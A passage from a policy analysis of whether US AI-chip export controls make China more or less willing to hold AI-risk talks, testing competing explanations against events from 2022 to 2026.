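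A lead of eighteen or twenty-four months might not frighten China much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which Beijing accepts a gap of one or two years for about a decade while it builds up its own chip industry. If that is right, McGuire is aiming for a gap that Beijing already plans to accept. Bauschard has the opposite worry, that an overwhelming lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became durable. In that case China would be afraid, as the theory requires, but it wouldn't respond by negotiating.

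American incentives are also a problem, because China gains from an agreement only if it restrains American AI, and the further ahead the United States is, the less reason it has to accept restraints. ABC News reported that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes that, he is unlikely to give up part of an even larger lead for an agreement.

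### Do the controls produce the lead?

Even if an American lead makes China more willing to talk, it doesn't follow that chip controls do. Domino Theory points out that Bessent never specified what part the controls play in that lead. The order of events in 2026 also makes the controls harder to credit. The H200 approvals loosened them in January, the Mythos announcement caused alarm in China in April, and the agreement to talk came in May. If a sense of American superiority led Beijing to talk, its most recent cause was a new model, Mythos. Defenders of the controls can reply that without the earlier rules, a Chinese company might have built such a model first.

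Rhodium Group estimates the future effect of stricter enforcement by comparing the AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

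Strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on Chinese factories, and strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese output leaves the same gap as a looser policy with slow growth. This matters for *q*, because Beijing's hopes of catching up depend on where it expects to be in 2030 as well as next year. (McGuire's 2 percent implies a gap of about fifty to one, but he counts only what China produces in a year, whereas these figures include the American chips that Chinese firms own or rent.)

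McGuire also gives no calculation to convert a gap in computing power into his eighteen to twenty-four months. One can make a rough estimate by assuming that models' ability depends only on computing power and that the leading developers quadruple the amount they use every year. Computing power would then double every six months, so doubling the computing gap would add six months to the gap in ability, turning eight months into fourteen. For the gap in ability to reach eighteen to twenty-four months, the computing gap would have to grow roughly three- to sixfold.

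That is probably too pessimistic about controls. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because companies use it to run more experiments and, increasingly, to have AI build its successors. But the company also says the current gap is narrow partly because of distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. Chip controls limit distillation only indirectly, by leaving those developers less computing power for it.

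### More talks now or better agreements later

McGuire's theory is about how chip controls will affect China's willingness later. He thinks China has long wanted an AI dialogue as a way to get American technology, and cites Chinese complaints about chip controls at the 2024 talks. By his account, then, frequent meetings would not be evidence that pressure was working. He advised Trump to use the Beijing summit to create the conditions for a future agreement rather than seek one there.

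Bessent's version does predict talks now, and talks followed. He was much less hopeful that China would accept restraint. In September he ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress (2026). The two statements are compatible if the current US lead is enough to bring China to talks but not enough to make it accept limits, which is roughly McGuire's view.

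Putting off agreement could do harm if pressure reduces contact in the meantime. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between experts helped the United States share permissive action links, devices that guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China, even though circumstances favoured it. McGuire would keep a dialogue open, which partly answers this concern, provided that Beijing sends people who know the subject.

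The long horizon also makes the theory hard to refute. If China refuses limits, supporters can say the lead isn't wide enough yet, and they can credit the pressure if it agrees. The deadline can also move. ChinAI notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the May 2026 memo predicts it by 2028.

McGuire's figures at least make it possible to test the claim that an American lead makes China willing to accept limits. Suppose the lead reached eighteen months and stayed there for a year or two, Chinese officials recognised it, and Washington offered limits that bound both countries. If China still refused anything costly, such as outside testing of its most capable models before release, that would count heavily against the claim. It would also count heavily against the claim if China accepted such a limit while the lead was eight months or shrinking. The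 incident channel doesn't count as such a limit, because it constrains neither country's models. The separate claim that controls produce the lead would fail if Washington enforced much tighter controls for several years and the lead stayed at eight months.

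## The view that Taiwan, tariffs and summits decide

Triolo and McGuire disagree about whether chip controls make Beijing more or less willing to engage, but both think the controls matter. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, gave more weight to the wider relationship. A week after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, he argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that it was impossible to "fully compartmentalise" AI dialogue from the overall state of relations. He expected "derailers", some of them unrelated to AI, and saw a risk that a Trump administration would suspend the talks. The two governments held no official AI dialogue during the first 20 months of Trump's second term, but his administration then restarted it.

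The Fudan University researchers credit the May 2026 Beijing summit, and its promise of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the 2026 thaw in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection from an American foreign policy committee. She writes that after the tariffs and export controls of 2025, each government recognised how much pain the other could still cause, and they settled into a "tactical truce". If she is right, AI talks restarted during a truce that had little to do with AI risk.

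Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment holds a weaker version of this view, in which the state of US-China relations makes AI talks easier or harder without determining whether they are possible. He wrote just before the May summit that there would "never be a good time" for AI diplomacy, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. He wanted a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them.

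The broader US-China relationship could affect AI talks in two ways, even if chip controls play no part in Beijing's decisions. Beijing may suspend talks to punish Washington for something unrelated, such as an arms sale to Taiwan. Summits can also lead to talks, because leaders want something to announce and officials have a deadline to meet.

### Taiwan and the suspended talks

Since the start of 2022, Beijing has twice stopped talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan, the self-governing island that it claims as its territory. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China halted eight kinds of contact. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) gives her visit as the only reason. China cancelled military talks between theatre commanders, on defence policy and on maritime matters.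 It suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. Climate and drugs have nothing to do with Taiwan, so Beijing presumably chose them because Washington valued them.

The first broad chip controls came two months later. Anyone whose analysis starts in October 2022 will therefore find few official talks, and may blame the chip rules for a break in talks that began with Pelosi's visit. The suspensions also left Beijing with fewer talks to cancel, so its response to the chip rules might have looked milder even if they had angered it as much as the visit did.

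What happened next doesn't fit a simple story about chips either. According to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023), relations seemed likely to improve after Biden and Xi met in Indonesia in November 2022, the month after the chip rules. They collapsed again after the United States shot down a Chinese spy balloon. (The meeting may have reflected plans that the two governments had made before October, so it is only modest evidence that the rules did little damage.)

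Most of the suspended talks resumed with the November 2023 summit, 15 months after Beijing had halted them. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records the resumption of all three sets of military talks and of counternarcotics cooperation. It also notes "recent positive discussions" between the two climate envoys, so climate talks had already restarted. It doesn't mention the suspended talks on returning illegal immigrants or on legal assistance. At the same meeting, the leaders affirmed the need for government talks on AI, a month after Washington had extended the chip controls.

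The United States Institute of Peace's *Biden and Xi at APEC* (2023) expressed hope that regular military exchanges would prevent further "tit-for-tat cancellations". Eight months later, China stopped another set of talks, on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. According to The Post's *China halts nuclear arms talks with US* (2024), the two governments had held one round in November 2023, their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years.

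China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024) is a transcript of the briefing at which Lin announced the suspension. He said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks. He could easily have blamed chip controls as well, because a Bloomberg reporter had asked him earlier in the briefing about possible new limits on chip trade with China. In response, Lin condemned "malicious attempts to block and suppress" the Chinese chip industry, but he didn't connect them to arms control. However, he also complained of unspecified "things that severely undermine China's core interests", which could include chip controls.

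The dates of the arms sales show that Beijing treated AI and nuclear weapons differently. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists two packages for Taiwan, worth $375 million together, that Washington approved in December 2023 and February 2024, and $2 billion in military financing that Congress approved in April. China still came to Geneva in May to discuss AI. Washington approved two more packages, worth $660 million together, in June, and China suspended arms-control talks in July. The planned second round of AI talks never took place, possibly because of the same dispute. But in November 2024, while China was still refusing to hold nuclear talks, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, an agreement that concerned both AI and nuclear weapons.

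Arms control has been slow to recover. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) dates the last US-Chinese meeting on the subject to November 2023. In September 2026, American officials said they had been talking quietly with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). On 15 October, the Chinese embassy in Washington said arms-control consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests, as reported in Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks but did not set out any steps to limit weapons.

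### AI inside the trade talks

AI talks had already restarted by the time of that embassy briefing. On 20 September 2026, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They mainly discussed trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the meeting as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and the first to include a dialogue on AI.

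The summit set the timetable for the AI talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, and by July officials expected it to take place before Xi's visit, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent said in New York that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", according to Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026). Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026) reported that he also told reporters the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel for such incidents and a further exchange in November, the month of the next leaders' meeting.

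Xinhua's list of eight summit outcomes puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The summit also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also reports Chinese plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years.

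But the governments could have agreed on AI separately and announced everything together because their presidents were meeting. To show that AI depended on the other items, we would want to see a dispute over one of them holding it up. There is some evidence against this, because the AI channel went ahead even though China's limits on rare-earth exports were still a problem at the end of the summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes the White House as still working towards "appropriate levels" of shipments.

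AI may also have ended up in the trade talks simply because Bessent, whom Trump trusted with both subjects, was already running them. A senior American official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China", so it made sense for Bessent to lead. Bessent had also worked on AI at home, including helping to repair the administration's relations with Anthropic. Whatever the reason, the arrangement makes the AI talks more vulnerable to a trade dispute than they were in Geneva, where officials met specifically to discuss AI. At the summit, the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If the trade consultations broke down and officials continued to use the AI incident channel, that would be strong evidence against the view that the wider relationship determines China's willingness to engage on AI risk.

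### Comparing AI with the other tracks

One way to test this view is to compare the history of AI talks with that of military, climate and drug-control talks. If they all stop and restart together, the likely cause is the overall US-China relationship. If only the AI talks stop, or if they stay stopped after the others resume, the cause is something specific to AI, which makes chip controls a likelier explanation.

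| Track | August 2022 | November 2023 | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military talks | China cancels three sets | Resume | Not in China's announcement | Memorandum on crisis communication promised |
| Drug control | China suspends | Resumes | Not in China's announcement | Both governments cite joint work |
| Climate | China suspends | Already under way again | Not in China's announcement | Missing from Xinhua's list |
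| Nuclear arms control | No formal talks | First round in almost five years | China suspends | No formal talks |
| AI | No official talks | Leaders back government talks | Not in China's announcement | First dialogue of Trump's second term |

The summits of 2023 and 2026 fit the relationship view well, since progress on AI came together with progress on military talks and drug control. The suspension of talks in August 2022 doesn't test the view, because there were no AI talks to suspend. The military talks resumed in 2023, but AI was a new subject, and the two governments might have wanted to discuss it that year even if relations had been mediocre.

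These joint advances are weaker evidence than they look. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Suppose that AI had a 90% chance of appearing beside trade and drugs in a summit announcement if the relationship decides, and a 75% chance if China's own fears about AI decide. The second figure is high because governments save their announcements for summits. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, which should barely change anyone's mind. Cases in which the tracks separate can tell us more. If Beijing had only a 10% chance of agreeing to something on AI during an arms-control freeze if the relationship decides, but a 40% chance if AI has its own logic, the nuclear statement of November 2024 would favour the second explanation by four to one. (All four percentages are invented, and someone who thinks Beijing freezes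 only the talks closest to the offence would put the 10% higher.)

AI also lagged behind other US-China talks in 2025 and early 2026. The two governments held seven rounds of trade consultations before the one that included AI, and Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, almost a year before the New York talks. By the test above, this delay suggests a cause specific to AI. Chip controls are one candidate, but American reluctance is a better one, because Gewirtz recalls that the Trump administration at first didn't want a dialogue on AI safety. The leaders also don't seem to have needed to settle chips first. After the May summit, where they discussed AI safety, the US trade representative said that export controls hadn't come up, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

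A thaw in relations doesn't revive talks on every subject. China and the United States were discussing climate at the time of the 2023 summit, but it is missing from the outcomes of September 2026. The most likely reason is that the Trump administration had little interest in it. Better relations seem to give both governments the chance to talk, and each government's priorities affect what they discuss. This fits Singer's version of the view better than the claim that relations decide everything.

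A weakness of this test is that Beijing may choose which talks to stop based on the offence. In 2024 it responded to arms sales by stopping arms-control talks, which were closely related to the offence and which Washington wanted. The AI talks might have survived because they were less related to the offence, or because Beijing had more to gain from them. In either case, we can infer little from their survival about how Beijing would respond to an offence that *is* about AI, such as a chip rule.

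### Are the controls part of the bad relationship?

Those who think chip controls matter a lot have a good reply, which is that the controls are one of the reasons relations are bad. Harjani made this point in the same RSIS commentary, quoting the Chinese account of the Geneva meeting, in which China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions in AI. He expected export controls to remain a source of friction in later rounds. Chinese commentators also tend not to separate the grievances. When Beijing suspended arms control talks because of Taiwan, Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) cited Chinese analysts who complained that Washington was still focused on "containing China's development".

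The reply can hold even when Beijing honestly names Taiwan as its reason. Suppose relations stand at 9 on a ten-point scale, an arms sale lowers them by 4 points, and Beijing suspends talks whenever relations fall below 4. The sale alone leaves relations at 5, so the talks survive. If chip controls have already lowered relations by 2 points, the same sale leaves them at 3, and the talks stop. Beijing would correctly blame the arms sale, but the talks would have survived it without the chip controls. Lin's July 2024 answer does not rule this out.

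The argument is weaker for August 2022, when Beijing halted more kinds of talks than at any other point in this history. The broad chip controls didn't exist yet, although Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei and other Chinese firms. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was enough to stop climate talks without them. Relations also improved in 2026 while most of the controls remained in force, so the controls alone aren't enough to keep relations bad.

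The controls could also have helped AI talks through their effect on the wider US-China relationship. In Hsiao's account, the truce came about because both governments had seen what tariffs and export controls could do to their economies. Her description of export controls that could have "paralyzed global supply chains" fits Chinese limits on rare earths at least as well as American chip rules. But CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says that Beijing, facing economic trouble at home, was trying to forestall both new tariffs and new export controls. If the prospect of more chip rules gave Xi another reason to want a truce, and the truce made room for AI talks, then the controls contributed to the talks. Showing that chip controls affect relations therefore isn't enough to show that they made China less willing to engage.

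## The view that China's own priorities and fears about AI decide

In 2021, a year before the first broad US chip controls, an advisory body to China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that called for keeping it under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chaired the body, and the controls can't have been his reason for worrying about AI. If people like Xue and the party leaders they advise decide whether China engages, the controls may matter little. A related explanation is that Beijing takes an interest in talks when a new AI model frightens it, and chips play a minor part in that too.

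### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Besides Xue, they included Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became its public champion. Some of them hold strong views about the danger of AI. Yao, for example, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about it.

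These experts found a model to copy through their foreign contacts. Several Chinese scientists signed international statements on catastrophic AI risk in 2023, and Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit that November despite controversy. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes there, and Chinese experts began to want one of their own. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to comments by Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States. Rival groups then competed to become China's institute, and people set up websites claiming to represent one.

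This history suggests that foreigners influenced Chinese engagement mostly through invitations and examples. The network launched even though the United States had tightened its controls twice in the previous three months, first on high-bandwidth memory and then with the AI Diffusion Rule. That is some evidence that the founders and their backers weren't reacting to each new chip rule, though the network might have been stronger without the controls.

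Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The network's design fits this. They found no sign of dedicated staff or a separate budget, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The network didn't test models itself, though some of its member institutions did, and its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. A government that mainly wants to take part would attend meetings and commit itself to little, but we would expect the same if chip controls had made it suspicious, so this behaviour can support either explanation.

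But the safety ideas have had some effect inside China. After AI companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry produced a domestic version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This happened without an agreement with Washington or a concession on chips.

### What party leaders have said about AI risk

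The party's most authoritative early endorsement of AI safety came at the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting at which the leadership sets out economic and social plans for the next five years. The plenum adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Its decision listed this goal with public safety problems such as pandemics, but didn't specify which AI risks the system should address. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Singer and colleagues note that an official in Jiangsu province later wrote of the need for research on "frontier safety technology", which is closer to what Western safety researchers mean by AI safety.

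On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. However, most of Xinhua's summary is about developing AI, and Xi also told the party to master high-end chips and basic software.

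Xi returned to the subject in public in July 2026, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI and keep it under human control (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls the speech Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She says he had raised loss of control over future technologies in general at another Politburo session in January. The official summary of that session, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions only guarding against "related risks". But the lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which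 belongs to the AI safety network, so the leadership has heard from at least one of the network's members.

Arcesati doubts that Xi necessarily means by "controllable" what AI safety researchers mean. Party texts on AI use the Chinese word constantly, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The April 2025 summary uses it in the last sense when it calls for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI software and hardware. Counting the word to measure concern about AI risk would therefore also capture concern about dependence on American suppliers, a concern that chip controls increase.

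The timing of these three events doesn't closely match changes in the US chip rules. The Third Plenum met nine months after one tightening and five months before the next. The 2025 Politburo session came in the same month as the curb on the H20, while Xi's 2026 speech came half a year after the H200 loosening. Xi's language on risk became more prominent through both the tightening and the loosening. This slightly favours the domestic explanation, though three dates are too few to support a strong conclusion.

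### The appeal to developing countries

China also has a diplomatic reason to discuss AI governance, because it wants influence and customers in developing countries. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at the Shanghai conference that July, has 13 points, and safety is the tenth. It asks governments to assess risks, build systems for testing AI, and share information about threats. Several other points are about helping the Global South with infrastructure, data and training, and the plan names the United Nations as the main channel.

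On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Representatives of 29 countries founded it a year later, on 16 July 2026, as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among them, as well as Russia and Brazil. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. A government plan released the next day covers access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

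Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a way to compete with the United States over AI governance and to move developing countries onto Chinese AI products. She won't believe it is gaining support until a broader range of countries joins. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

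If Schaefer is right, Beijing would have wanted something like WAICO even if it could buy all the chips it wanted and had no fear of AI. WAICO is good evidence that China wants to lead on AI governance. It is much weaker evidence that China is willing to discuss dangerous models with the United States, which builds most of them, because training places and weather warnings aren't talks about AI risk.

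### Alarm over Mythos

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials found extreme risks "a bit abstract" because China was more interested in applying AI than in building the most powerful models.

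Mythos made one of the risks concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a limited version to a group of mostly American companies to find and fix flaws in their software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, includes a warning from China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC that Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government services use some of the same software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Chinese security companies were not in the group and would have to find and fix those flaws on their own. An anonymous security researcher, who admitted to exaggerating, told a Chinese technology outlet that half the people in internet security should "jump into a river" if Anthropic's account was true.

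Chinese officials seem to have been worried too. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises a New York Times report that, at a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos and they refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. In August, Bloomberg's sources said Chinese officials believed models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. The Chinese officials also asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use the model for normal purposes.

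This explains the timing of the renewed interest in talks better than any chip measure does, since the agreement to talk came five weeks after the announcement but about four months after the H200 loosening. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions about reviving talks, though the newspaper doesn't say whether any of those officials were Chinese.

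But Mythos may have restarted the talks mainly by changing minds in Washington. Sullivan, like Gewirtz, recalls that the Trump administration was at first uninterested in a dialogue, and he dates the change to the spring of 2026. He also says Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had accepted the need for cooperation years earlier, though they saw it as less urgent than the Americans did. If so, China was already somewhat willing, and the United States was the side that lacked interest. Sullivan thinks Beijing has since come to see the issue as more urgent, but he left office in January 2025, so this may be an inference rather than something he learned from Chinese officials.

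The request in Singapore is better evidence that something changed in Beijing, but it was a request for Mythos rather than for limits on AI models. Fear of Mythos could lead China to seek access to it, build an equivalent or prepare retaliation, and The Standard reports that officials were working on countermeasures in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. The fear also didn't make Beijing receptive to a slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that people in China saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. Beijing seems to have been more afraid of what Americans might do with Mythos than of advanced AI in general.

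### Danger from China's own models

China's progress in AI could also make it more willing to talk. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of powerful models as a distant concern while their own models lagged. She thinks that now these models are approaching the frontier, China has to address shared safety concerns if it wants credibility as a leader and customers abroad. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-source model, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks.

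A more direct reason, according to Singer and colleagues, is that a dangerous model built in China would probably give its leaders more trouble than a foreign one that most Chinese people can't use. Chinese researchers have begun to look for such dangers. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites tests for extreme risks by the Shanghai AI Lab, whose results Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his own company's.

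If Lu is right, China becomes more interested in safety as the American lead shrinks. This is almost the reverse of McGuire's theory that a growing American lead would make China negotiate.

### What each explanation predicts

If China's own priorities and fears decide whether it engages on AI risk, its engagement should follow party meetings and new domestic rules. Chinese delegates should raise concerns abroad that resemble the party's worries at home, and a new American chip rule should make little difference to when China engages or what its delegates raise. The safety network fits this view fairly well, since its founders launched it seven months after the Third Plenum and soon after the US had tightened its chip controls twice.

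If fear of AI drives China's engagement, that engagement should follow startling model releases and focus on the dangers those models revealed. After Mythos, Beijing should want to discuss hacking and should send people who understand it. If Chinese interest rose suddenly after a chip concession, with no party decision or new model to prompt it, that would count against both fear and China's own priorities as explanations.

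These predictions could easily come true by chance. If notable models come out at random, on average 12 times a year, any given meeting has about a 68% chance of falling within five weeks of the latest release, even when releases have no effect on meetings. The chance falls to about 9% if we count only models as alarming as Mythos and they appear about once a year. So the coincidence in 2026 is some evidence for this view, but only if we can identify alarming models without relying on whether talks followed.

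AI releases also affect China's leaders in different ways, and one that impresses them can make them more eager to race. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Xi and other leaders met its chief executive and put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth.

### How the controls could shape both

Even if Beijing acts on its own priorities, American chip controls may have helped shape them. In the April 2025 summary, the call for Chinese chips comes well before the warning about risks, and leaders trying to escape dependence on the United States may be reluctant to accept anything that slows them down. But some of this emphasis on development has other causes. Singer and colleagues trace the party's turn towards AI innovation in 2023 partly to its wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The controls also affect the safety network directly,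 because Washington has put one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on an export blacklist.

The chip controls have also given China a grievance to share with developing countries. When he proposed the cooperation organisation, Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" and complained of a shortage of AI chips, according to Reuters (2025). The action plan calls for removing "technology barriers", and Xi's 2026 speech opposes "overstretching the national security concept". Yet Li made his proposal in the same month that Washington agreed to resume H20 sales, so it was hardly a response to the latest American measure. Without the controls, China would probably still have courted developing countries, perhaps with fewer complaints about barriers.

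Finally, chip controls may have made Mythos more frightening by holding back Chinese models. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top AI labs had been complaining about a lack of computing power even before Mythos, and that some had said they might never catch up. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the same newspaper that money was also a problem. He said OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading listed Chinese AI companies. Anthropic also decided who could use Mythos, so China's exclusion wasn't a result of the chip rules.

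A simple model shows why it is hard to say which way this effect runs. Let *A* be the ability of the best American models and *C* that of the best Chinese ones. Suppose that Chinese willingness *W* depends on fear of the American lead, with weight *a*, and on concern about China's own models, with weight *b*:

*W* = *a*(*A* − *C*) + *bC* = *aA* + (*b* − *a*)*C*

Chip controls lower *C*, which makes China more willing to engage if *a* is greater than *b* and less willing if *b* is greater than *a*. If the two weights are equal, the controls don't change China's willingness, even though that willingness depends entirely on what AI can do. An American breakthrough like Mythos raises *A*, which makes China more willing in all three cases. We therefore can't learn from the Chinese reaction to Mythos whether holding back Chinese models makes China more or less willing to engage. A better test would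 be a period in which Chinese models improved quickly while American ones did not improve, but in 2026 both advanced within a few months of each other.

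## Whether engagement fell after controls were tightened

If chip controls quickly make China less willing to discuss AI risk, its engagement should fall in the weeks after Washington tightens them. In October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026, Washington tightened the controls within a month of a meeting at which the two presidents discussed AI. The four explanations imply different Chinese responses each time.

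| Explanation | After 17 October 2023 | After 2 December 2024 | After 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls put China off | Declines Britain's AI summit, or attends and signs little; keeps AI out of the Biden–Xi summit | Breaks off AI contacts; backs away from the nuclear statement | Downgrades the Shenzhen meeting or keeps AI off the agenda |
| Controls draw China in | Attends, and asks for chips or accepts limits | Seeks new talks with Washington | Offers more on AI than in September |
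| The wider relationship decides | AI advances with military and drug talks | AI waits for the next US president | AI stays on the agenda while the trade truce holds |
| China's own priorities decide | Brings proposals it was already preparing | Stands by the nuclear statement; goes to the Paris summit | Repeats its earlier position |

McGuire's theory doesn't really belong in the second row, because it concerns a lead that takes years to build. Events a few weeks apart can test only the simpler idea that pressure gets Beijing to agree to talks.

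### October and November 2023

Beijing knew that the October 2023 rule was coming. American officials had told their Chinese counterparts to expect an update around the first anniversary of the original controls, according to Freifeld and Alper's *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month* (2023). On 28 September, a BIS adviser also told a defence conference in London that the agency hoped to publish the rule the next month, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Official Says Updated Chip Controls Coming in October* (2023).

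The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 17 October. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that the rule stopped using the speed of the link between chips to decide which chips to restrict. Nvidia had reduced that speed to make the A800 and H800. The rule added a limit on "performance density", meant to block future workarounds, and required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. BIS also blacklisted 13 more Chinese entities the same day.

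The next morning, Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) calls for a system to test AI according to its level of risk, joint work against misuse by terrorists, and UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", an obvious complaint about chip controls.

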